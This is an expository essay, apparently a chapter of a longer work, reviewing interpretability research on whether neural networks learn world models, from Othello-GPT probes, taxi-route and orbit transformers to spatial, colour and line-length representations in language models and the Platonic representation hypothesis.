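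The choice of labels can determine whether a linear probe detects the board. Let *m* be +1 if a disc belongs to the player about to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent, and let *t* be +1 on black's turns and −1 on white's. The disc is black when *m* × *t* is +1 and white when it is −1. If the network encodes *m* along some direction, a linear probe can read it, but no weighted sum of *m* and *t* gives their product. A linear probe for colour could therefore find almost nothing even if the network encodes the whole board simply.

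This encoding suits the task because a move's legality depends on which discs belong to the player making it, not on their colour. It also loses no information, since anyone who knows whose turn it is can work out the colours. Nanda and colleagues take the episode as a warning against projecting our preconceptions onto a network. Uexküll similarly warned against describing an animal's surroundings in human terms.

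The simpler encoding also makes edits simpler. Nanda and colleagues changed an opponent's disc into the player's own by adding the probe's "mine" direction to the network's activity at every layer. This left 0.10 errors per position, compared with 2.72 without the edit. They could also erase a disc, which left 0.02 errors.

Two later papers examine how the network organizes its representation of the board. *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* (2026) points out that a collection of separate probes does not reflect the distinction between squares and colours, and uses probes that treat the two as distinct concepts. *MetaOthello* (2026) trained one transformer on several sets of rules under which the same moves lead to different boards. The network used largely the same board encoding for all of them, and probes trained under one set of rules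 could change its predictions under another.

### Local rules of thumb

A programmer would compute the board by starting from the opening position and applying the moves in order, with each update depending on the one before. Othello-GPT cannot do this over a whole game, because a game has up to 60 moves and the network has only eight layers for sequential steps. It has to work out much of the board in parallel.

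According to one reading of the evidence, the Othello network works out the state of the board with a large collection of local rules of thumb. For example, researchers found a neuron that roughly implements the rule that if a player has just moved to A4, and B4 and C4 are both occupied, then B4, C4 and D4 probably belong to that player. The rule doesn't depend on who owned the discs beforehand, so it is sometimes wrong, and other parts of the network have to correct it.

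In *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025) looked for such rules systematically by trying to predict each neuron's activity with a decision tree, a series of up to four yes-or-no questions about the board and the last move. In layer 5, the trees accounted for more than 70% of the variation in activity for 913 of 2,048 neurons. Some neurons responded when discs along a particular diagonal made a particular move legal.

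They then switched off the neurons that matched a given pattern. For squares away from the centre, this cut the move's probability to below 1% of its original value in 7.7% of positions where that pattern made the move legal, but in only 0.76% of positions where a different pattern made it legal. The neurons therefore do roughly what the trees describe. But the network usually still predicted the move without them, so it must have other ways of doing so. Singh and colleagues also cite work on circuits that carry changes of ownership from one move to the next and do not follow local rules.

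The rules of thumb are mostly compatible with a world model, though people sometimes present them as an alternative to one. The trees take the owner of each square as input, so the rules they describe for finding legal moves depend on a representation of the board. Messy rules can still produce an accurate board, but they make it less likely that the network has one general rule for flipping discs, since a neuron that handles A4 to D4 does nothing for the same pattern elsewhere.

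The network doesn't always need the whole board to predict legal moves. Nanda and colleagues found that, from about the middle of the game, it often computed them at an earlier layer than the one where a probe could read every square correctly. A cruder method may be enough when few squares are empty, because most of those squares are legal moves. Late-game edits to the network's internal board showed that the board still affected the predictions, leaving an average of only 0.11 errors, against 1.99 without the edits.

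Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026), in *From States to Dynamics*, measured the total probability that the network gives to illegal moves, a stricter test than checking its top choice. This probability stays low for most of the game but reaches 7.1% by move 58. They also fed illegal moves to the network and measured how far its internal state jumped from one move to the next. A score based on these jumps weakly distinguished illegal moves from legal ones, ranking an illegal move above a legal one about 68% of the time.

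### Replications and stricter baselines

Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models, including versions of LLaMA and Mistral, on Othello games. After training on the full set of random games, every model made an illegal move less than 0.1% of the time. When the models had to produce two moves in a row, the error rate rose to between 2.8% and 6.2%. After training on only 20,000 games, the error rate for a single move was between 24% and 42%. Prior training on ordinary language usually made the models slightly worse.

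Yuan and Søgaard also compared the models' internal states and found that a linear map could align them closely, with up to 99% accuracy in some cases. They consider this stronger evidence that the models represent the board than earlier probes provided. The agreement does show that the result does not depend on one architecture. But networks trained on the same games could also agree because they had learned the same rules of thumb, so the interventions are stronger evidence than the comparison.

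The probe's success would also be trivial if the board were already obvious from the list of moves. *How High Is 0.6?* (Garg, 2026) proposes measuring this by estimating how well simple features of the input predict a variable and how well the full input could predict it, then calculating how much of the gap a probe of the network covers. Garg rechecked four influential probing studies, including the one on Othello, against what the input text alone could predict. Some of their claims held up, but the text largely explained others.

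### Beliefs about a hidden state

In Othello, the moves determine the board exactly, but a sequence often gives only partial information about the process that produced it. An observer can then at best assign a probability to each possible hidden state. In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) looked for these probabilities inside small transformers.

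Their simplest example is a machine that prints a 0, then a 1, then a 0 or 1 at random, and repeats. It has three hidden states, which we can call Zero, One and Random after what it will print next. An observer knows how the machine works but not where it is in the cycle. The observer's belief η gives a probability to each state, and seeing a symbol *x* changes it to

η′(*s*′) = Σₛ η(*s*) *P*(*x*, *s*′ | *s*) / *P*(*x*).

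Here *P*(*x*, *s*′ | *s*) is the probability that a machine in state *s* prints *x* and moves to *s*′. Dividing by *P*(*x*), the overall probability of *x*, makes the new probabilities add up to one.

At first each state has probability 1/3. Suppose the observer sees a 1. The machine cannot have been in Zero. The probability that it was in One and printed a 1 is 1/3 × 1 = 1/3, in which case it is now in Random. The probability that it was in Random and printed a 1 is 1/3 × 1/2 = 1/6, in which case it is now in Zero. The total is 1/2, and dividing each probability by it gives 2/3 for Random and 1/3 for Zero.

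Now the observer sees a 0. If the machine was in Zero (1/3 × 1 = 1/3), it is now in One. If it was in Random (2/3 × 1/2 = 1/3), it is now in Zero. The two cases are equally likely, so One and Zero each have probability 1/2.

| Symbols seen | Zero | One | Random | Chance that the next symbol is 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| 1 | 1/3 | 0 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| 1, 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
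| 0, 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1/2 |

The last two rows give the same prediction for the next symbol but different predictions for what follows. After 0, 1 the machine must be in Random, so the next two symbols will be 00 or 10. After 1, 0 they will be 01, 10 or 11. An observer who remembered only the odds for the next symbol could not tell these two cases apart.

Because the three probabilities add up to one, each belief is a point in a triangle. Each corner stands for certainty about one state, and the centre for the starting belief. This machine produces only seven points, but other processes produce infinitely many. Shai and colleagues trained a transformer on Mess3, a process with three hidden states and three symbols. The possible beliefs about its hidden state form a fractal, a pattern of triangles within triangles.

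They recorded the network's activity as 64 numbers for every possible input, then used linear regression to find the plane that best matched the correct beliefs. The points on that plane formed the same fractal. It appeared gradually during training, and it still appeared when they fitted the regression to 20% of the inputs and checked it on the rest. When they shuffled the beliefs among the inputs, the regression put every point near the centre, so the fractal was not just a product of the regression's flexibility.

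In Mess3, beliefs that are far apart also tend to give different odds for the next symbol, so the fractal might reflect only those odds. Shai and colleagues therefore used a second process, which generates two random bits and then a third that is 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. It has 36 possible beliefs, many of which give the same odds for the next symbol. Distances between the network's internal states closely matched distances between beliefs, with an *R*² of 0.95 (where 1 is a perfect match), but poorly matched distances between next-symbol odds, with an *R*² of 0.31. The network therefore distinguished beliefs that gave the same odds for the next symbol but different odds for later ones, although it was trained only to predict the next symbol.

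This pattern appeared only when Shai and colleagues combined the activity of all the layers, and was missing from the final layer. That makes sense because the final layer only has to give the odds for the next symbol, while the network can use the activity of earlier layers in its later predictions. Training can therefore favour keeping a distinction that doesn't help predict the next symbol but may help predict a later one.

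The evidence comes from regression rather than edits, so strictly it shows only that the information can be decoded. The processes are also tiny. But the theory predicted an intricate shape in advance, which makes a coincidence unlikely.

### Taxi routes with valid turns and a wrong map

Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) reached a much less favourable result in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*. They took the start and end points of real taxi rides in Manhattan, computed routes between them on a map of 4,580 intersections and 9,846 one-way stretches of street, and trained transformers on the lists of directions. The networks chose a valid next turn nearly 100% of the time and usually found the shortest route. A probe could also read the taxi's current location from their internal activity.

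Predicting valid moves is weak evidence that a network models the board, as Vafa and colleagues show with a variant of Connect Four. Players drop discs into seven columns, each with room for 1,000, until the board is full. A program that has no information about the board and always gives each column the same probability suggests only valid moves in over 99% of states, because columns are rarely full. This objection is weaker for Othello-GPT, since an untrained network gets 93% of its Othello moves wrong.

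Vafa and colleagues therefore designed two tests that cover longer continuations. If two sequences lead to the same state, a network should allow the same continuations after both. They call this compression, in a different sense from data compression. If two sequences lead to different states and a continuation is possible after only one of them, the network should allow it only after that one. They call this distinction. In the printing machine, for instance, a network should accept 00 after 0, 1 but reject it after 1, 0.

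The taxi networks did badly on these tests. Vafa and colleagues also reconstructed the street map that each network's outputs implied. The maps contained streets with impossible directions and flyovers above other streets. These errors mattered when the researchers forced detours. With detours at only about 1% of turns, the share of valid routes fell from nearly 100% to about two thirds.

A network can evidently encode where a taxi is without encoding how the streets connect. It may have a model of the environment's current state but a poor model of how that state changes. Li and colleagues disagree with Vafa's group about what to test. Li's group looks at a network's internal activity because a program could behave perfectly by looking up its moves in a table. That is a good reason not to rely on behaviour alone, but a taxi network that fails on detours still lacks something that a usable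 map would provide, whatever a probe of its internal activity finds.

Vafa and colleagues found that networks trained on random walks through the city did much better than those trained on efficient routes, and they found a similar contrast in Othello. As Cao and colleagues describe it, a network trained on championship games may predict a move after one opening but not after another, even when both openings lead to the same board. Replacing a small fraction of its moves with other legal ones makes most of its games invalid. The network trained on random games doesn't have these problems.

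Cao and colleagues conclude that a network that has only memorized statistics can still make almost no illegal moves, and that a probe can still decode the board from it almost perfectly. But the championship network fell well short of that in the original experiments, where its top move was illegal 5.17% of the time and the best probe misread 9.4% of squares. It was also trained on about 112,000 games, and the other network on 20 million, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the games' variety from the effect of their number.

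Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement*, tried to improve the taxi networks by training them to predict several steps ahead. Their analysis suggests that this training makes the internal states for histories with the same future more similar, as needed to pass the compression test. On graphs of city streets, states did become more similar when they led to the same place two steps later.

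But training a network to predict several steps ahead also had a harmful side effect. Suppose the only routes in the data are A–C–E and B–D–E. A network that must predict two steps ahead learns that C and D both lead to E. Training it to get from A to E then strengthens the link from A to D as well as the one from A to C, although no street joins A to D. Zhong and colleagues reduced such errors by also requiring the predicted internal states to match the states that the network reached later in the route. They report more valid routes and better resistance to disturbances on both the Manhattan data and artificial graphs.

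### Orbits without a force law

Johannes Kepler described the orbits of the planets accurately decades before Isaac Newton explained them with a law of gravity. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa, Chang and colleagues asked whether a network that predicts orbits also learns Newton's law. They trained a transformer on simulated solar systems until it predicted the planets' next positions almost perfectly. Then they trained it further to output the force on a planet, and used a program that searches for formulas to find the law the transformer's answers followed.

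Newton's law is *F* = *Gm*₁*m*₂/*r*². The force is proportional to both masses and falls with the square of the distance between them. The search instead produced formulas that had no physical meaning and differed between samples of solar systems. The network seemed to have learned local approximations rather than a single law that worked everywhere.

A network could predict orbits this well without learning Newton's law of gravitation. Suppose a planet moves in a circle at constant speed. If it moved through 3 degrees in the last time step, it will move through 3 degrees in the next. Under Newton's law, a planet four times as far from the same sun covers one eighth of the angle in the same time, because angular speed is inversely proportional to distance to the power 3/2. But a network that receives the recent positions can measure the angle directly, so it doesn't need this relationship.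 Elliptical orbits take more work, but a few recent positions still reveal a great deal about the next one.

The test therefore measures something that the original training did not require. It is a fair way to find out whether the network discovered the law anyway, and the network did not. It is weaker evidence about what the network encodes, because further training may not use information that is there. Vafa, Chang and colleagues also applied their method to Othello networks and found that these tended to treat two boards alike when the same moves were legal next. This fits poorly with the result of Shai and colleagues, whose network kept such states apart, but the tests differ. Shai and colleagues measured internal activity directly, while Vafa, Chang and colleagues measured how networks generalized after further training on a new task.

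### What prediction requires a network to keep

Brodjian, Hobley and Perona (2026), in *When Generative Models Act as Simulators*, kept the network design and the method fixed and changed only the rules of the game. They trained one network on standard Othello and three on simplified versions. Discs never flip in two of the three simplified versions, and two of the three let a player move to any empty square next to one of their own discs, without having to trap any of the opponent's.

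They scored probes from 0, for always guessing a square's most common content, to 1, for a perfect reading. They scored edits from −1, when the network's predictions still match the original board, to +1, when they match the altered one. One kind of edit shifts the network's activity along the direction found by a linear probe. The other replaces the activity at one layer with the output of a separate small network, trained to produce typical activity for any given board.

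| Rules | Probe of the move list | Probe of the network | Edit along the probe | Edit by replacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.79 | 0.98 | +0.82 | +0.81 |
| Move next to own disc, with flips | 0.89 | 0.95 | +0.35 | +0.66 |
| Move next to own disc, no flips | 0.99 | 0.99 | −0.23 | −0.03 |
| Standard moves, no flips | 1.00 | 1.00 | −0.95 | −0.93 |

The board was easiest to read in the versions of the game where changing it had the least effect. In the last version, every game fills in the same chequered pattern, but in a different order, so each square always has the same colour. A probe can therefore read the colours perfectly even from an untrained network, but the network does not ever have to represent colour separately from whether a square is full.

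The third version is harder to explain because its legal moves do depend on colour. But without flips, a disc keeps the colour of whoever placed it, so the network can probably get the colour from the move list when it needs it, without compiling a board first. Edits by replacement did succeed, at +0.86, when Brodjian and colleagues trained the small network for a single point in the game. So information about colour does affect the predictions, but apparently in a form that changes as the game goes on.

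Brodjian and colleagues explain these differences with the same theory that Shai and colleagues used. Two histories belong to the same *causal state* if each possible future is as likely after one as after the other. A perfect predictor has to distinguish causal states, but not histories within the same state. In standard Othello with random moves, almost any difference between two boards will eventually affect which moves are legal, so the causal state is close to the full board. Because pieces flip, working out the board from the moves also takes a lot of computation, so it is efficient to do this once and use the result for all predictions. Edits worked best in the middle layers, as we would expect if the network did this.

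Brodjian and colleagues found a different pattern in a simulated world where two discs drift in straight lines. The network receives each moment as a row of 128 brightness values and predicts the next row. A probe could read the discs' positions and speeds quite well, with a score of 0.87. Edits along the probe failed, at −0.10, while edits by replacement reached +0.59. The researchers think the network shifts its recent rows along and gradually refines an estimate of the next one, without using the discs' two-dimensional positions. This is much like predicting an orbit from the last few steps.

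If this explanation is right, a network should keep more information about the world when its internal state has to support more predictions. To test this, they showed each moment from a different viewpoint and gave the network that viewpoint only after it had computed its internal state. In a version with eight brightness values, edits along the linear probe improved from +0.21 to +0.55. The gain disappeared when the network could reread the whole history after receiving the viewpoint. Similarly, the simulated foragers of Berke and colleagues needed an encoding that preserved order only because they had to use the same encoding for every goal.

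The taxi results also fit this account, although the experiments weren't designed to test it. A set of efficient routes contains no wrong turns, so a network can predict them well without encoding what a driver could do after one. Predicting those routes more accurately would not fill that gap. Random walks and random games include far more of the possible continuations, and they show whether two histories lead to the same location or board position.

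For the same reason, a network would have more use for the law of gravity if recent positions did not already show how a planet was moving. For example, it might have to predict how objects released from rest at different distances begin to fall towards the sun.

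## Language models that know the world through text

A language model learns from text by people who have already looked at the world, decided what was worth mentioning and put it into words. This is less direct than learning from Othello moves, which are determined by the rules of the game, or from taxi routes, which are limited by the streets of Manhattan. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) compares a word to an index in a codebook that speaker and listener share. The word "car" doesn't describe the wheels, so the listener supplies them from memory, and whatever was peculiar to the speaker's car is lost.

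Putting experience into words loses a lot of information. Across 17 languages, speech carries about 39 bits per second, while our senses take in roughly a billion. People also attach different meanings to the same words. Researchers who compared 100 people's ideas of common nouns such as "penguin" found between 5 and 13 measurably different meanings for each. Researchers can also measure how much of the world's structure survives in text, but that is a separate question from whether text alone can give words meaning.

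### Tokens in place of senses

Before a language model processes a text, a program called a tokenizer splits the text into tokens (words, parts of words and punctuation marks from a fixed list) and replaces each token with its number on that list. For a model that takes only text, these numbers are the entire input. If "tin" is a single token, its number does not show that the word has three letters or that it starts like "time". A reader can see the columns of a table at a glance, but the model receives the table as one long sequence, with nothing to mark which entries line up vertically.

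Tokenizers can also split words in misleading places. In *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc (2025) give the example of "therapist" split into "the" and "rapist", and cite work on tokenizers that break up Chinese characters or mishandle prefixes that signal negation. They argue that perception organizes a situation into objects and intentions before a person judges it, whereas a tokenizer only cuts up a string. They conclude that language models learn how language behaves and do not represent the world.

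That conclusion doesn't follow from how the tokenizer works, because tokenizing is only the first step. Later layers can combine neighbouring tokens and learn what the combination stands for, and a model can even infer some information that isn't explicit in the tokens.

### Counting characters without seeing them

Old emails, source code and court rulings often break their lines at a fixed width. To predict where a line will break, a model needs the number of characters in the line so far, the usual width, and the length of the next word. Tokens provide none of these directly. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) studied how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku makes this prediction. They wrapped ordinary prose at widths from 15 to 150 characters. By the third line of a passage, the model usually predicted the breaks correctly at every width.

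In one example, each line is limited to 50 characters, and the current line, "element with atomic number 13, also called", has 42. Adding a space and "aluminum" would make 51, so the line has to break. If the atomic number is 50 instead, the next word is "tin", which fits because the line would then have 46 characters, including the space.

A linear probe can read the character count from an early layer almost perfectly (*R*² = 0.985). Gurnee and colleagues found that the network represents this count with ten features, or recurring patterns of activity, that each respond to a range of counts, rather than with a single number that rises along the line. One feature is active from about 35 to 55 characters, and another from about 45 to 65. The researchers compare these features to place cells, neurons that each fire when an animal is in a particular part of its surroundings. The ranges widen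 at higher counts, much as animals' sense of number gets coarser for larger quantities.

Together the features trace a curve that twists through six dimensions. On a straight line, 150 positions would have to either lie very close together or stretch to extreme values. The curve also makes it easier to compare the current character count with the line width. Some of the network's attention heads, components that carry information from earlier tokens to the current one, rotate the curve for the current count so that it lines up with the curve for line width when the count is slightly below the width. Several heads do this at different offsets, and their combined output gives the number of characters left on the line. Later layers compare this number with the length of the word the model is about to produce.

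Gurnee and colleagues showed that the network uses this information. When they removed the six-dimensional part of the activity, predictions got much worse only where the next token was a line break. Replacing it with the average activity for a different count could change whether the model broke the line before "aluminum". The character count is therefore an internal representation, not just information that can be decoded from the activity.

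They also used what they had learned to build an illusion. In records of changes to code, the string "@@" marks where a passage starts, and some of the counting heads respond to it as they would to a line break. Inserting "@@" into the aluminium example, while keeping the line the same length, drew those heads away from the real line break and disrupted the prediction. Most of the 180 other character pairs they tried had only a moderate effect. A cue that is reliable in code records misled the network here, much as polarised light from a shiny tombstone misleads a dragonfly.

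T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* describes similar position features in models with public weights. These features resemble place cells, but the resemblance doesn't show that a model moves through a text as a mouse moves along a track. Brains and networks could each have arrived separately at using overlapping ranges to cover a continuous quantity, since this is efficient.

### Contents a model can report

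A model that tracks line width might still be unable to answer a question about it. Anthropic's 2026 paper *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* examines which internal contents a model can put into words and reason with. For each token in the vocabulary, the researchers calculated the direction in the model's activity that, on average over a thousand varied texts, most raises the chance of the model producing that token, now or later. The averaging picks out contents that the model can generally mention. Only about 25 of these directions are strongly active at once.

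The researchers tested whether the model uses these contents by swapping them. Given the phrase "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", Claude Sonnet 4.5 answers 8, and the direction for "spider" becomes active although the word never appears. When they swapped it for the direction for "ant", the answer became 6. Across 50 two-step questions like this, swaps produced the intended new answer 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

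These directions account for a small part of the model's activity. When the researchers split the model's representation of a concept in two, the reportable part held only 6–7% of the variation. Yet swapping that part for another concept's brought the new concept into the model's top five answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when they swapped the rest.

Other behaviour doesn't depend on the reportable contents. The researchers gave the model a Spanish passage and replaced "Spanish" with "French" in those contents. The model then named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez when asked for a famous author who wrote in the passage's language, but it still continued the passage in Spanish when asked to.

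The contrast was sharpest for line width. While a model was continuing wrapped text, no number words appeared among the active directions, and swapping any count in the forties for one in the sixties left the line break where it was. When the model was asked how long the line was, number words did appear, and the same swap changed its answer from 46 to 65. The model apparently encodes line length in one form for breaking lines and in another for answering questions. A model's failure to report something is therefore poor evidence that it lacks the information, and a failed swap shows only that the behaviour doesn't rely on the form that was swapped.

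The method finds only concepts that a single token can name. The paper borrows the term "global workspace" from a theory of consciousness but takes no position on whether models have experiences.

### Maps, dates and colours

Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, looked for representations of real-world locations and dates in Meta's Llama-2 models. They fed the models news headlines and the names of places, historical figures and artworks, recorded the activity at the last token of each, and trained linear probes to predict coordinates or dates from it. For the largest model, the probes reached an *R*² of 0.91 for places around the world and 0.84 for the years in which historical figures died, but only 0.36 for places in New York City.

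A probe might succeed even if the model has no map. Suppose the network encodes only which country a place is in. A probe trained on coordinates could then learn where each country lies and put every French town in the middle of France. To check this, Gurnee and Tegmark trained probes with one country left out. For each place, they measured error as the share of places whose predicted positions were closer to its true location than its own predicted position was. Guessing would give an error of 0.5. Leaving out a country raised the error in the largest model from 0.07 to 0.16. The probes put the missing country in roughly the right direction but not in the right position, which Gurnee and Tegmark consider weak evidence for a real spatial encoding.

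The evidence that the model uses its map of places and times comes from tests on a few single neurons. When one "time neuron" was fixed at different values, the model predicted different decades for a song, a film and a book. Switching off a "space neuron" made the model worse at predicting "Europe" after a description of Mount Etna. Switching off another space neuron most affected the prediction of climate codes, but the words before each code, such as "tropical savanna", already determine it, so it is unclear whether the neuron was supplying a location. These tests show that some neurons related to place and time affect the output, but not that the model uses the whole map.

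A later experiment comes closer to testing whether a model uses an internal map. According to *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025), Chen and colleagues shifted a model's activity for a city away from the position that a probe associated with the city's true coordinates, and the model became worse at naming the city's country. The activity that the probe reads therefore affects the output. But a network that encoded only countries would probably fail in the same way, so asking which of two cities lies further north would be a better test.

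Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, tested how much of the result requires a language model. He used static word vectors, lists of numbers that summarize which other words a word tends to occur near. Each word has the same vector in every context, and he averaged the vectors of the words in a name. The same kind of probe predicted coordinates from these averages with an *R*² of 0.50 to 0.59, and years of death with 0.42 to 0.57. Vectors for whole Wikipedia entries, which separate places and people that share a name, did as well as the smallest version of Llama-2 on years of death.

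Llama-2's vectors still predicted coordinates clearly better than the other kind, but mostly because they put places in the right country. Within a country, neither kind ordered places well. Neighbouring towns share weather, food and languages, so associations between words carry real, nontrivial information about geography. Successful decoding therefore can't show that the network has built a map.

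The evidence that models use spatial information is stronger for small scenes described in a prompt. Tehenan, Moya and colleagues (2025), in *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models*, decoded the positions of objects and found through interventions that models use them. *From Human Cognition to Neural Activations* (2026) also reports that changing spatial information in the middle layers changes a model's answers, but that this information fades quickly and different spatial tasks share little of it, whereas an animal's cognitive map serves many tasks.

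Colour is a harder case, since reading about red doesn't let anyone see it. *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?* (Abdou, Kulmizev and colleagues, 2021) compares the distances between 18 common colour words in three language models with the distances between the colours in CIELAB, a colour space in which nearby points look alike to people. The two sets of distances were significantly correlated, and the correlation disappeared when the researchers shuffled the colours. For instance, violet's neighbours in both spaces include purple, lavender and pink.

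Abdou and colleagues showed only that colour information can be decoded from language models, and simple statistics again accounted for much of the result. On a score for mapping colour words' vectors onto the CIELAB colour space, the models' best layers reached 0.74 to 0.78 when the words appeared in sentences, while plain counts of neighbouring words reached 0.70 to 0.72. Xie and Alanwar mention a parallel in people born blind, who learn from language what animals look like and agree with sighted people about most features, but least about colour.

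### Why predicting text is compressing it

These results make more sense once we see what training rewards. Suppose a weather diary uses only four words: sun, rain, snow and wind. Each day takes 2 bits to record, so three days take 6. A model that predicts the weather can shorten the record. It might give sun a probability of 1/2, rain 1/4, and snow and wind 1/8 each.

Arithmetic coding divides the interval from 0 to 1 in proportion to these probabilities. Sun gets the part from 0 to 1/2, rain the part from 1/2 to 3/4, and so on. To record "sun, sun, rain", the sender picks the sun part, then the sun part of that (0 to 1/4), then the rain part of that (1/8 to 3/16). Every binary fraction that begins 0.0010 lies in this interval, so the four digits 0010 identify it. A receiver who has the same model and knows that the diary covers three days can repeat the divisions and recover the entries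 exactly.

The final interval is 1/2 × 1/2 × 1/4 = 1/16 wide, and log₂ 16 = 4 bits. In general, a text with tokens *x*₁, *x*₂, … takes about

*L* = −Σ log₂ *p*(*x*ᵢ | the tokens before it)

bits, give or take a bit or two for the whole text. The usual training objective for a language model is the average of this same sum, apart from the unit. Improving the score and shortening the code are therefore the same thing. If the weather really follows the model's probabilities, the average cost is 1.75 bits a day. A model that had sun and rain the wrong way round would average 2 bits and save nothing.

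Anything that helps a model predict the next token, whether a habit of phrasing or a fact about the world, reduces the number of bits needed to encode the text. When Gurnee and Tegmark switched off the space neuron while the model processed the sentence about Mount Etna, encoding "Europe" took nearly 3 more bits. But the equivalence between prediction and compression concerns only the total number of bits, so it doesn't show whether a model reduced that total with a map or with many word associations.

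### The blurry JPEG

The code in the diary example loses nothing because the receiver has both the model and the message, whereas a chatbot's user has only the model. Llama-2 was trained on about two trillion tokens, or some 8 terabytes of text at four characters each. The weights of its largest version take up about 140 gigabytes, which is nearly 60 times smaller than the text, so they can't contain all of it.

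The writer Ted Chiang described this loss in a 2023 New Yorker essay, *ChatGPT Is a Blurry JPEG of the Web*. JPEG is a format that shrinks pictures by discarding detail. Chiang starts with a German construction company that photocopied a floor plan. The plan gave three rooms different areas, but the copy, though sharp, gave all three the same area, because the photocopier had stored similar-looking labels only once. Chiang suggests that a chatbot's confident falsehoods are the same kind of error, in which plausible details replace those lost in compression.

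The comparison explains why a model may give the gist of an article correctly and invent a quotation from it. It explains less well how a model handles new input, because a JPEG reproduces one picture, whereas Claude wraps lines of text that nobody had written before. Chiang anticipated part of this when he pointed out that the best way to compress a million worked sums is to learn arithmetic, though he took ChatGPT's mistakes with large numbers as a sign that it hadn't. Later models do compute. In the Anthropic paper's experiments, 21, then 42, then 49 became active in successively later layers as Opus 4.5 worked out (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, and interventions confirmed the order.

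A language model keeps what helped it with prediction, which may not be what a reader cares about, whereas a JPEG discards detail by fixed rules suited to the human eye. In *From Tokens to Thoughts* (2025), Chen Shani and colleagues compared how language models and people group items, using lists that psychologists had asked people to sort into categories such as birds and fruit. They scored each way of grouping the items by adding the number of bits needed to say which group an item belongs to and a measure of how widely the items in a group differ, with lower scores being better.

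If four birds and four fruits are sorted into two groups, naming an item's group takes 1 bit. If one of the birds is a penguin, giving it its own group raises the average to about 1.41 bits but leaves a group of birds that are more alike. Shani and colleagues found that groups taken from language models matched human categories fairly well and scored better than them on this trade-off. But the models were poor at capturing how typical a member is, such as that a robin is a more typical bird than a penguin. Xie and Alanwar summarize that models compress more than people do and lose fine distinctions that people keep.

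The score slightly favours the models, because a clustering program chose their groups to keep differences within each group small. People also don't necessarily need concepts with low scores. The score only reflects how few bits the concepts take and how compact the groups are, and people's many goals can require distinctions that make it worse.

### One representation for every model?

If many models compress descriptions of the same world, they might end up with the same encoding. In 2024 Minyoung Huh and colleagues at MIT proposed that networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality, whether they learn from pictures, text or other data. They called this the Platonic representation hypothesis, after Plato's view that the things we perceive are shadows of ideal forms. Discover Magazine's *AI Systems Are Converging On the Human Perception of Reality* gives two of their reasons: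 one reality produces all the data, and networks tend to find simple solutions, which narrows the range of solutions that larger networks reach. A third reason, similar to the argument about frogs with several goals, is that fewer encodings can serve many tasks than can serve one.

Huh and colleagues tested the idea on 1,024 pictures from Wikipedia with their captions. For each picture, they listed the ten other pictures that a vision model encoded most similarly, and for its caption, the ten other captions that a language model encoded most similarly. The score was the share of pictures in the first list whose captions appeared in the second, and more capable language models scored higher. *Seeing Through Words, Speaking Through Pixels* (2025) also supports convergence, reporting that the agreement between vision and language models reflects subtle distinctions that people make too.

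Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, repeated the test with more pictures. With 1,024 picture-caption pairs, a vision model and a language model scored 0.135, which means they shared between one and two neighbours out of ten, compared with about 0.1 by chance. With 15 million pairs, the score fell to 0.008, while scores between two vision models or two language models stayed between 0.35 and 0.62. In a small collection, both models may match a red car to the only other car. In a large one, the vision model finds a car in the same pose, while the language model finds a caption that names the same make.

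The score held steady when Koepke and colleagues always took the closest 1% of the collection as neighbours, so that the list grew as the collection did. So vision and language models agree about broad categories but not about detail. Longer captions improved agreement, but only up to 100 to 250 words. On a measure of agreement about which pictures are more alike, a vision model and a language model scored only 51–58% as high as two vision models.

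Whether the agreement is still growing depends on the test. Koepke and colleagues found that recent language models no longer follow the earlier trend when ranked by reasoning benchmarks, but partly follow it when ranked by benchmarks closer to text prediction. In *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (2026), Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues found that the trend continues if the captions are clean and informative. They too found much less agreement between vision and language models than between models of the same kind.

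Other critics question the measurements. Koepke and colleagues cite two studies. In one, by Tjandrasuwita and colleagues (2025), agreement depends on how much information the two kinds of data share. In the other, by Gröger and colleagues (2026), most evidence of overall convergence disappears after a correction for network size. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) uses this second result to argue that, without an account of what determines a representation's content, supporters of the hypothesis may mistake chance correlations for a shared picture of reality.

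Some recent support comes from how models use their representations, not just from what can be decoded from them. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) compares the directions that make a language model produce a word with those that make an image classifier choose a class, and finds that a single rotation roughly matches one set to the other. A rotated direction from a text-only model also changed which object a vision-language model named in part of an image. But the classifier's classes are human words, and a vision-language model usually contains a language model, so the systems are not very independent.

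### A world model made by speakers

That lack of independence suggests that the models may instead agree because people made their data. Koepke and colleagues say we should expect models trained on overlapping internet data to agree on broad categories. People mostly photograph things they have words for, so even a vision model trained without text learns from a human selection of the world.

*Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) attributes the similarity among language models to shared data and design. On one measure, untrained models were more alike than trained ones (0.864 against 0.612), so a high similarity score doesn't prove that models have learned the same thing. But this result doesn't show why trained models are still similar. We would expect some agreement whether it came from shared data and design or from the world that the shared text describes.

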